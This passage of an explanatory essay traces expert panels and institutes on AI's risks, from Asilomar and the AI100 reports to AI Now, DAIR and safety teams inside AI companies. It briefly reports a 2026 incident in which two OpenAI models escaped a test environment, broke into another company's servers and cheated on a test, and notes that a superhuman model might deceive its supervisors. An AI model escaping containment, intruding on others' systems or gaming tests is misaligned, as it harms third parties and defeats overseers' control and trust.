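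About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms. Experimenters would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants temporarily ruled out a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines based on the agreement and made them a condition of its grants.

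Asilomar's admirers point out that the scientists acted before anyone had been hurt. They also chose rules that were easy to reverse, which is close to what Collingridge later recommended. Laboratories started with strict precautions, and the institutes relaxed most of them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

But the people who wanted to do the experiments had also decided how dangerous the work was. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of the work at its universities for several months while a board of local residents reviewed it. The board let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards, so consulting the public need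 not have led to a ban.

### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, chaired the new panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, nearly all of them AI researchers. Among them were Sebastian Thrun, whose team's robot car had won a race across the Mojave desert in 2005, and Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Their instructions mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and included responding to concerns about losing control of machines.

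David McAllester led a group on the pace of progress and on control, Milind Tambe led one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz led one on ethics and law. The members talked by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar in February 2009.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs' report does not include that explanation, and comes closest with a remark that AI researchers found their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a fair reason to expect a very intelligent machine late, but Good's argument was about what would happen once somebody had built one. Some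 members did want researchers to define an intelligence explosion properly and work out how likely each version was, which Bostrom later attempted in *Superintelligence*.

The panel was better on near-term dangers. Its members imagined malicious software that would study a person or organisation for a long time and then act in secret, and they wanted research on defences before any criminal tried it. They also asked what would happen when machines seemed to care about people but felt nothing.

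Horvitz and Selman acknowledged that the two Asilomar meetings had little in common. The biologists had met during a moratorium, while a new technique was developing fast. The AI researchers saw "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" in their field, and nobody was proposing to stop any experiments. No funding agency was ready to turn their advice into conditions on grants, either. AAAI's page on the panel still has only the chairs' interim report and slides from a briefing.

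In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the panel saw no great urgency, and that the warnings came from outside AI and sounded alarmist. He writes that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. The case for worrying about superhuman machines was much the same as before. The researchers had been waiting for evidence from their own laboratories, which is reasonable for most questions but leaves little time if the problem takes decades to solve.

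### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz concluded that the panel's questions were too large for a single study, so he proposed studying them for at least a century. Stanford University accepted the proposal in 2014. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the idea to the AAAI panel. Horvitz and his wife, Mary, endowed the project, usually called AI100, so it doesn't have to find a new donor for each report. According to AI100, a standing committee frames the questions and recruits a new panel every five years to answer them.

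The first panel had 17 members under Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas. Five of them had served on Horvitz's AAAI panel, as had four of the seven people on the standing committee. The panel drafted its sections in a single day at a conference in February 2016. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, admit that the hurry left the panel less varied in geography and discipline than they had wanted. They also say the panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. This kept the tone sober, but the panel therefore spent little time on the possibility that AI would advance much faster than its members expected.

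AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covers subjects such as transport, health care, policing and work in a typical North American city, so the panel left out military uses. On long-term risk, it found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon and probably not possible. The second claim about robots is far stronger than the first, but the panel gave it only half a sentence. Its members worried more that public fear would slow AI down or drive it underground, and warned that badly informed regulation would be a "tragic mistake". But they did ask governments to hire people who understood AI and to spend more on research into fairness, security and privacy.

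The panel's forecasts have a mixed record. It expected self-driving cars to be commonplace soon, and cited a prediction of wide adoption by 2020. Panel member Astro Teller ran the laboratory that was then developing Google's self-driving cars. By 2026 driverless taxis were operating in several American cities, but most people still drove themselves. The panel was right that home robots would stay confined to narrow jobs because reliable hardware is expensive.

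The panel's largest mistake was to underestimate how general AI systems would become. It described them as specialised, with each application needing years of research and careful construction. It expected some older methods to return as researchers reached the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Two years later, Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI science fiction and argued that driving a car and folding laundry require very different algorithms. By the end of 2022, people were using a single language model to write essays, translate and program.

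Critics of the first report had wanted a wider range of perspectives, so the standing committee added experts in ethics and the social sciences and paid for two workshops chosen from more than 100 proposals. Michael Littman of Brown University chaired the second panel, whose members included legal scholars, a philosopher and a sociologist. The committee also wrote twelve standing questions for AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), so that later panels could answer them again and readers could compare the answers over time.

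AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) is mostly about harm that was already happening. The panel describes a program that picked out patients who might benefit from extra medical care. Its designers had excluded race but included each patient's predicted future costs. Black patients with the same medical needs cost $1,800 a year less on average, so the program underestimated how ill they were. The panel mentions loss of control over AI only briefly, at the start. It describes this as more concerning as systems improved, a noticeable change from 2016, but does not examine how it might happen.

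Littman's panel named the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an important advance, but thought AI would probably remain very far from human abilities unless it was tied more closely to the physical world. The panel also listed independent mathematical discovery as an open challenge. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months later, and by 2026 AI systems were solving well-known open problems in mathematics.

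The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a 127-page document in which a panel led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge admits that the previous report did not foresee ChatGPT. The first panel had hoped to replace ideas from science fiction with realistic ones. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the third panel's main findings, including that risks once regarded as pure science fiction are now emerging. The panel's evidence includes an incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into another company's servers to cheat on the test.

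Wooldridge's panel also covers present harms at length. It reports that weapons in active conflicts have already made lethal decisions without a person involved, and that recordings and photographs no longer count as reliable evidence. It warns about chatbots that befriend children and simulate affection, which the AAAI panel had worried about in 2009. On jobs, it cites an estimate that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other work. But a Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours. Infobae noticed that the panel finds no sign of AI's impact in the economic figures in one chapter, but in another reads American productivity in 2025 as an early sign.

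The panel expects progress to depend less on larger models and more on efficient algorithms and systems that reason before they answer. This forecast deserves some caution because Stone's panel had also thought that the leading method was approaching its limits. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) advertises a talk in which Wooldridge planned to ask why the field's insiders had underestimated how much the transformer would achieve.

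### Puerto Rico and a second Asilomar

The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 the institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people who feared that AI might cause human extinction. The guests included Bostrom, Russell, Hassabis and Elon Musk. The institute did not invite journalists.

The institute then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and listed topics ranging from computer security and software verification to law and unemployment. Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers. Signers did not have to stop anything or believe in an intelligence explosion, so they committed themselves to very little. But it became easier for a computer scientist to work on safety without seeming eccentric.

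Musk gave the institute $10 million for research a few days later. Nearly 300 teams applied, requesting about $100 million in total. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 projects, which received about $7 million, including some money from Open Philanthropy. The grants averaged about $190,000, and the largest, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under Bostrom. A second round in 2018 gave about $2 million to ten projects. Several members of the 2009 AAAI panel, among them Thomas Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, won grants in the first round. That panel had recommended more research on understanding the behaviour of complex systems but had no money to fund it. Like Michie, the institute was trying to build a research field, but it had a donor willing to fund the work.

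In January 2017 the institute took more than 100 people to Asilomar, where they produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of those present. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become. The 2009 panel had been far more confident on this point. Hassabis and Altman both signed the principles, but nobody could enforce them, and their companies have competed hard ever since. By contrast, the biologists' agreement had lasted because laboratories that ignored it could lose their grants.

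In March 2023 the institute published another letter, asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who had incorporated a new AI company that month. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Berg had needed only ten co-signatories in 1974, but they included people who would otherwise have done the experiments, and they had far less money at stake.

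### What other researchers thought

A panel of 17 or 25 people may not represent its field. Oren Etzioni, who sat on both the AAAI panel and the first AI100 panel, polled AAAI's fellows in 2016 about when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, and about 92 per cent thought it was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni presented this as proof that the experts were not worried. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had asked about timing, not danger. Someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years may still want to prepare for it.

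In the survey by Grace and colleagues that same year, the median respondent put a 5 per cent chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and nearly half wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. These answers are consistent with the AI100 panel's statement that no threat was imminent. But the panel's remark that superhuman machines were probably impossible looks like a minority view, since the respondents as a group gave even odds of such machines within decades.

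Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 and received replies from 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the forecast a year earlier. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Researchers are also not especially good forecasters. In 2016 they had expected machines to need several decades to prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals.

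AAAI convened another panel for a report published in March 2025. Francesca Rossi, then the outgoing president, led the panel, which covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026). Its members included Horvitz, Selman, Etzioni and at least four others from the 2008 panel (AAAI, 2025). This time the panel also surveyed the community, and 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general AI. The survey at least lets readers see how much people in the field disagree, whereas the 2009 report mostly gave the panel's overall view.

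### Insiders as judges

These panels have technical authority, and officials pay attention to it. According to Grosz and Stone, the 2016 report helped shape a series of White House workshops, and Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak when announcing a national AI strategy. Panels also cost little, because their members already have salaries and expertise. Because AI100 has an endowment, no legislature can close it as Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

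The panels were too optimistic about cars and far too cautious about general-purpose systems. Self-interest, the usual complaint about forecasts by AI builders, does not explain this very well, because it should have led the panels to oversell everything. Some panellists did work for companies that sold AI, and public fear of AI would have been bad for all of them. But it is more likely that they knew in detail how hard their current methods were to use, and judged the future by that. Outsiders have not been reliably better at forecasting, as Good's prediction for 1978 shows.

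The five-year cycle is a more practical problem. A minister who relied on the 2021 report would have had no new one until four years after ChatGPT appeared. AI100 started the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, partly to fill the gaps between reports, but figures on investment and test scores do not replace a panel's judgement. Wooldridge's panel warns that its own report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it. However, the cycle does require each panel to look at what the last one got wrong.

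Kennedy's complaint about the biologists also still applies. The 2026 panel writes that AI affects billions of people who have had almost no say in its development, and wants its direction to be a collective choice. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Infobae, 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of the American public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. AI100 now recruits sociologists and philosophers as well as computer scientists, but its panels include only experts, and it has no equivalent of Denmark's consensus conferences.

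## AI Now and DAIR, institutes that study present harms

The first AI100 panel tried to predict how AI would affect a city in 2030. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker were more interested in the people it was already affecting, such as defendants whom a program had rated likely to reoffend. They organised a symposium on the subject with the White House in 2016, and in November 2017 they launched the AI Now Institute at New York University.

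Both founders still worked for companies they meant to study. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led a research group at Google. Six of the university's schools supported the institute, and the American Civil Liberties Union helped it decide which communities to study. Luminate, a funder backed by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, records in *The AI Now Institute* that it granted the institute $1.5 million over 44 months.

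Whittaker helped lead a walkout of Google employees in 2018. The following April, she told colleagues that she would have to give up her work at AI Now to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating against her, and she left the company that July.

The AI Now Institute has operated independently since mid-2022. It takes no money from corporate donors, and its foundation grants are generally not tied to particular projects. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-of-centre groups, names the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation among its funders. Refusing corporate donations protects the institute from technology companies' influence, but it still depends on a few foundations continuing to approve of its work.

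In its early years the institute published annual surveys of AI's social effects. The first recommendation of the *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) was that agencies in fields such as criminal justice and welfare should stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. In 2019 Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Crawford looked at 13 American police jurisdictions that had used or developed crime-prediction software while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful policing. In nine, they found evidence that the software had probably used data from the period of misconduct. If officers had stopped people illegally in one district, the software could send more officers there. The researchers had to rely on public documents, which rarely showed exactly what data a system used.

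### The algorithmic impact assessment

AI Now's best-known proposal was meant to get that information before an agency bought the software. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman, Schultz and colleagues borrowed the idea from American environmental law, which makes federal agencies study a project's effects before approving it.

Suppose a city's education department wants software to rate its teachers. Before committing to it, the department publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", which should cover the rating software but not the spell-checker on an official's computer. It then discloses what the software is for, whom it will affect, how staff may use it and when it will start. The department also has to assess whether the software could be inaccurate or unfair, and say what it would do about that. Finally, it explains how outside researchers can examine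 the system once it is running.

Teachers, parents and other members of the public could comment on all of this. If the department refused to fix a serious problem after the comment period, they could complain to an oversight body or go to court. They might argue that the department had concealed a system, overlooked an important harm or let the seller hide too much as a trade secret. A successful challenge could stop the department from using the software. The department would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, and the public could comment on it and challenge it each time.

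Reisman and colleagues wanted the review to cover gifts as well as purchases, with good reason. The data company Palantir had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After a journalist revealed the arrangement in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract expire. European data protection law already required assessments of risky systems, but organisations did not have to publish these assessments or let outside researchers check them.

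The main weakness is that the agency assesses a system it probably already wants. Outside researchers and the threat of a lawsuit are supposed to keep the agency honest, but the researchers need funding, and few parents have the time or money to sue.

New York City was an obvious place to try the method because it had just created the country's first task force on automated decisions, with Whittaker as a member. In April 2019 two other members complained publicly that the city had not told them which systems it used. The task force's final report that November contained mostly general advice, and AI Now published a critical "shadow report" in December. A 2022 city law made agencies report their algorithmic tools every year, which gave New Yorkers some of the disclosure Reisman and colleagues had proposed, but no right to challenge a system before an agency adopted it.

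Canada's federal government went further with a directive that took effect in 2019. A department that wants to automate all or part of a decision about a member of the public must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The score puts the system on one of four levels, and at the two highest, a person must make the final decision. However, the rules include no public comment period, and compliance is hard to judge. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of 303 automated tools in the federal government, when the official site listed only 18 assessments. Some of the tools didn't need an assessment because they were too old to fall under the directive or did not make decisions about people, but nobody outside government could tell how many assessments were missing.

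Moss, Metcalf and colleagues noted in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) that impact assessments were gaining support among policymakers and company boards. The parts that spread most easily were those an organisation could carry out by itself. Reisman and colleagues had worried that without oversight, officials would treat an assessment as a formality.

### From algorithms to corporate power

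In 2021 AI Now's leaders went to advise the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The institute has since concentrated on the companies behind AI. Brennan, Kak and Myers West argue in *Artificial Power* (2025) that people should ask less whether ChatGPT is useful and more whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. They point out that a handful of companies control the computing power, data and staff that large models require. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which looked like challengers in 2023, relied on money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

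Brennan and colleagues also called the industry a bubble, with no profitable uses "even on the horizon", and said that AI fails at basic tasks in many real settings. AI has improved so much since June 2025 that this is now a poor description of what it can do. As they say, their argument about power doesn't depend on AI failing at these tasks, and better AI may well make the companies more powerful.

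Much of the AI Now Institute's work in 2026 has been about data centres. In April it published a toolkit to help state and local governments stop data centre expansion. Data centres are a clever target for an organisation without access to the companies' models, because a company can keep a model secret but usually needs local permission to build a data centre. In June the institute's staff testified to two congressional committees. In October it co-hosted a "People's AI Assembly" in New York, at which Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of the state's data centre moratorium. By then many voters opposed data centres for their own reasons, so it is hard to say how much AI Now contributed.

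### Timnit Gebru leaves Google

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial programs for identifying a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington.

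Bender, Gebru and their co-authors asked whether language models were getting too big. Training the models used a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change were unlikely to benefit from them. The training text also overrepresented some groups. To build GPT-2, for example, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men. Filtering could make the imbalance worse, since a list of banned sexual words might also remove pages where gay and transgender people discussed their lives. Bender and her co-authors wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

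"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Fluent text could therefore fool readers into thinking that somebody meant it. The phrase is a poor description of models that by 2026 were solving open problems in mathematics. But even a very capable model can reproduce the prejudices in its training text, so the paper's warnings about data don't depend on whether the phrase is accurate.

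According to Gebru, Google approved the paper in October 2020, but a manager told her in November to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why. She wrote that if the company would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a leaving date after her holiday. She also emailed an internal group for women, criticising the company's treatment of her and its record on diversity. On 2 December she learned that Google had accepted her "resignation" with immediate effect, but she said she had been fired.

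Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. In his account, Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met demands that included naming everyone consulted in the review, and the company had respected her decision.

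Both accounts agree that Gebru offered to leave under certain conditions, and that Google chose the date. Dean's explanation of the review is less convincing, because the usual remedy for a paper that leaves out relevant research is to add it, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. About 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, but did not say the company had been wrong about the paper.

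### The Distributed AI Research Institute

On 2 December 2021, exactly a year later, Gebru announced the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). It began with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center. "Distributed" means researchers can stay in their own countries instead of moving to a technology company's headquarters. DAIR also wants people affected by AI to help choose its research questions and to be paid for their work.

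DAIR's first research fellow, Raesetje Sefala, grew up in a South African township, one of the areas where the apartheid government forced Black people to live. Official statistics put townships in the same category as wealthy suburbs, which made it hard to track how townships had changed since apartheid ended. Sefala, Gebru and three colleagues combined satellite images with land-use records and building coordinates. They labelled every pixel in 6,768 images from 2006 to 2017 as a wealthy area, a poorer area, a non-residential area or vacant land. Other teams had spent over $1 million labelling datasets a seventh of the size.

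Sefala later told *MIT Technology Review* that the team had found that more than 70 per cent of the country's land was vacant and that townships had much less space than suburbs. The first figure is hard to interpret because much of a large, dry country has no buildings anyway. The comparison between townships and suburbs is more useful. Other researchers can also use the images to see how a particular neighbourhood has changed, and none of this work required a company's permission.

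In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR runs with German partners, people who label data and moderate content investigate their own workplaces in countries such as Kenya, Venezuela and Germany. They know things an outside academic would struggle to learn, including what managers tell staff and how the work affects workers at home. They are not a random sample, so their accounts can show that an abuse exists but not how common it is.

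### Two communities

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause cited *Stochastic Parrots* first among its evidence of AI's dangers. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter. They objected to its talk of future "digital minds" and said the harm came from companies exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power.

By then AI safety and AI ethics had different funders, conferences and admired figures. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examined how the safety side had recruited people and spread its ideas. It looked at the culture of the field through its online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI's progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A computer science student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, choose a job on the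 advice of people in the same network, and read safety research on its forums in the evenings. As members moved into companies, universities and policy organisations, governments would hear the same ideas from several sources at once.

Money from Open Philanthropy and, briefly, the FTX Foundation made this easier. Ahmed and colleagues describe the network well, but they deliberately did not examine other communities in depth, so their study cannot show how unusual the network is. AI Now also holds workshops, supports fellows and briefs officials. However, the safety community does seem more self-contained. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building its own intellectual ecosystem, the community escaped academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

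Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, tried to measure the separation between safety and ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way and examined who had written papers together. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within a group. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random.

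The gap is real, but some of the other results are weaker than they look. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups, and take this as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of it comes from a few researchers in any field having a great many co-authors. Also, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers were mixed, meaning they had written something that touched on both subjects, so the two groups were not closed to each other. The study leaves out the blogs and preprints where much safety work appears, and people can read each other's work without writing a paper together.

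In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the content of 3,550 papers instead. The 1,770 ethics papers came from two conferences, and most of the 1,780 safety papers came from a list of laboratories and individual researchers. In their titles and abstracts, ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harm that had already happened, and safety researchers wrote more about risks from future capabilities. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility, and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two sides should work together on these problems and stay honest about what they cannot agree on.

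### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Critics of extinction warnings argue that a speculative disaster draws limited attention and money away from people whom AI is hurting now. *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a committee of Britain's House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, and Bender add that the warnings benefit AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, and because debating what a future machine may decide to do draws attention away from what the company is doing today.

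The commercial argument explains some of what executives say, but it doesn't fit their lobbying well. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophes. The argument also doesn't show whether the danger is real, since a warning that helps a company can still be correct.

Those who worry about extinction reply, much as Good did in 1970, that even a small chance of such a great disaster deserves attention. *Big bang, low bar* criticises *Nature*'s editors for neglecting this principle. The principle is a good reply to someone who dismisses the risk as hypothetical, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on the risk, especially when other people are certain to suffer in the meantime.

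The two agendas also overlap. Outside auditors can check a model for both racial bias and dangerous abilities, and researchers who understand why a model made a decision can use that knowledge for either purpose. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose defining AI safety as the effort to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, which would include most of AI ethics. Kasirzadeh has argued that many smaller harms could accumulate until a society is too weak to survive a shock, which would make present harms part of an existential risk.

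AI Now has also taken up some questions of AI safety. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, rejects claims about extinction as unsubstantiated but wants AI companies to meet the standards of established risk assessment. When models misbehaved in 2026, her colleague Boyan Milanov blamed companies for neglecting ordinary cybersecurity. A safety researcher might worry more about why a model had tried to escape, but would also want the company to secure its systems.

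*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI. Those who had read about existential risk thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. This drop did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than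 existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as a refutation of the distraction claim. That goes too far, because five headlines on one day are not the same as years of news coverage, and the participants had no budget to divide. A minister's diary and a newspaper's front page do have limited space, and nobody has measured what extinction warnings displaced there.

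Funding for AI safety does not seem to have simply been taken from research on present harms. Open Philanthropy pays for much of AI safety, while AI Now and DAIR have relied on Ford, Open Society and similar foundations, which were not going to fund work on superintelligence. In November 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was constantly in the news, ten foundations, including several of these, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In 2025 a similar group promised $500 million over five years. The alarm about AI may even have helped them raise the money.

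## Research institutes inside AI companies

DAIR could map South African townships from satellite images without asking any company. But outside researchers need a company's permission to study what people type into a chatbot, or what a model can do months before its release, because AI companies keep chat records and unreleased models private. The companies' own researchers can often see both, but their employer pays them, can close their team and, as Gebru discovered at Google, decides what they may publish.

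### A partnership and a council

The companies first sought credibility through an outside organization. In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance on using AI responsibly. Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel, was one of its first two chairs. Companies provided most of the money, but universities and campaign groups could join, and people from outside industry held half the board seats.

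Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. It wrote that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult campaigners systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, but some of the founding companies sold facial recognition. Sellers and critics of a product may agree on how to use it, but they will rarely agree to ban it. The partnership also had no right to inspect its members' unreleased systems, so the campaigners made the companies look somewhat more respectable and got little information in return.

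On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, the think tank that had accused the Office of Technology Assessment of bias over Star Wars. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned, and on 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met. The council was to meet only four times that year and had no power over products, so dissolving it probably changed little, but the employees had shown that they could overturn a decision by senior management.

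### OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, which was valuable because experiments on large models need the same scarce chips as the company's products.

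The team's best-known experiment used a weak model to stand in for human supervisors. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from the much less capable GPT-2, including its mistakes. GPT-4 did better than GPT-2, and with some changes to the method it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. People might therefore be able to supervise a machine that is more capable than they are, though a superhuman machine might have a reason to deceive its supervisors, and GPT-4 had no reason to deceive GPT-2.

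Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes Leike's complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. Such integration can be a sensible way to organise safety work, but it left nobody in a position to ask for the promised chips. Outsiders could not check how many the team had received.

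Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

The company's separate Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, was not very stable either. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that it lost two heads between July 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI dissolved the team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

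### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, announced the Anthropic Institute in March 2026. The institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, and combined three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what new models can do, including whether they could help someone attack computers. Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research studies AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy.

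Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. Anthropic put Sarah Heck in charge of its lobbying and expanded that department at the same time. The separation is useful, but the two jobs still overlap. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark says the company wants lawmakers to understand the idea of self-improving AI before they start hearing about it in earnest.

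The first hires included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, who can return to his post there if he falls out with the company. Another, Zoë Hitzig, had resigned from OpenAI a month earlier. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate its users.

Anthropic promised that the institute would report "candidly" on what it learned from information available only to builders of advanced AI. The institute's agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, covers the economy, security threats, AI's behaviour in everyday use and AI that does AI research. One of its questions is how to hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which Good described in 1965. Anthropic also promises in the agenda that the institute will shape the company's decisions and give evidence to the Long-Term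 Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors. But neither the announcement nor the agenda gives the institute a protected budget or a right to publish when managers object.

### From conversations to a finding

The institute's economists produce the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Anthropic's model, Claude, to do. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas earlier reports each used a single week. Software labelled each conversation by what Claude produced, how much Claude decided for itself, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. Claude does much of this kind of labelling; for the January report, Anthropic (2026) asked it a fixed list of questions about anonymised transcripts.

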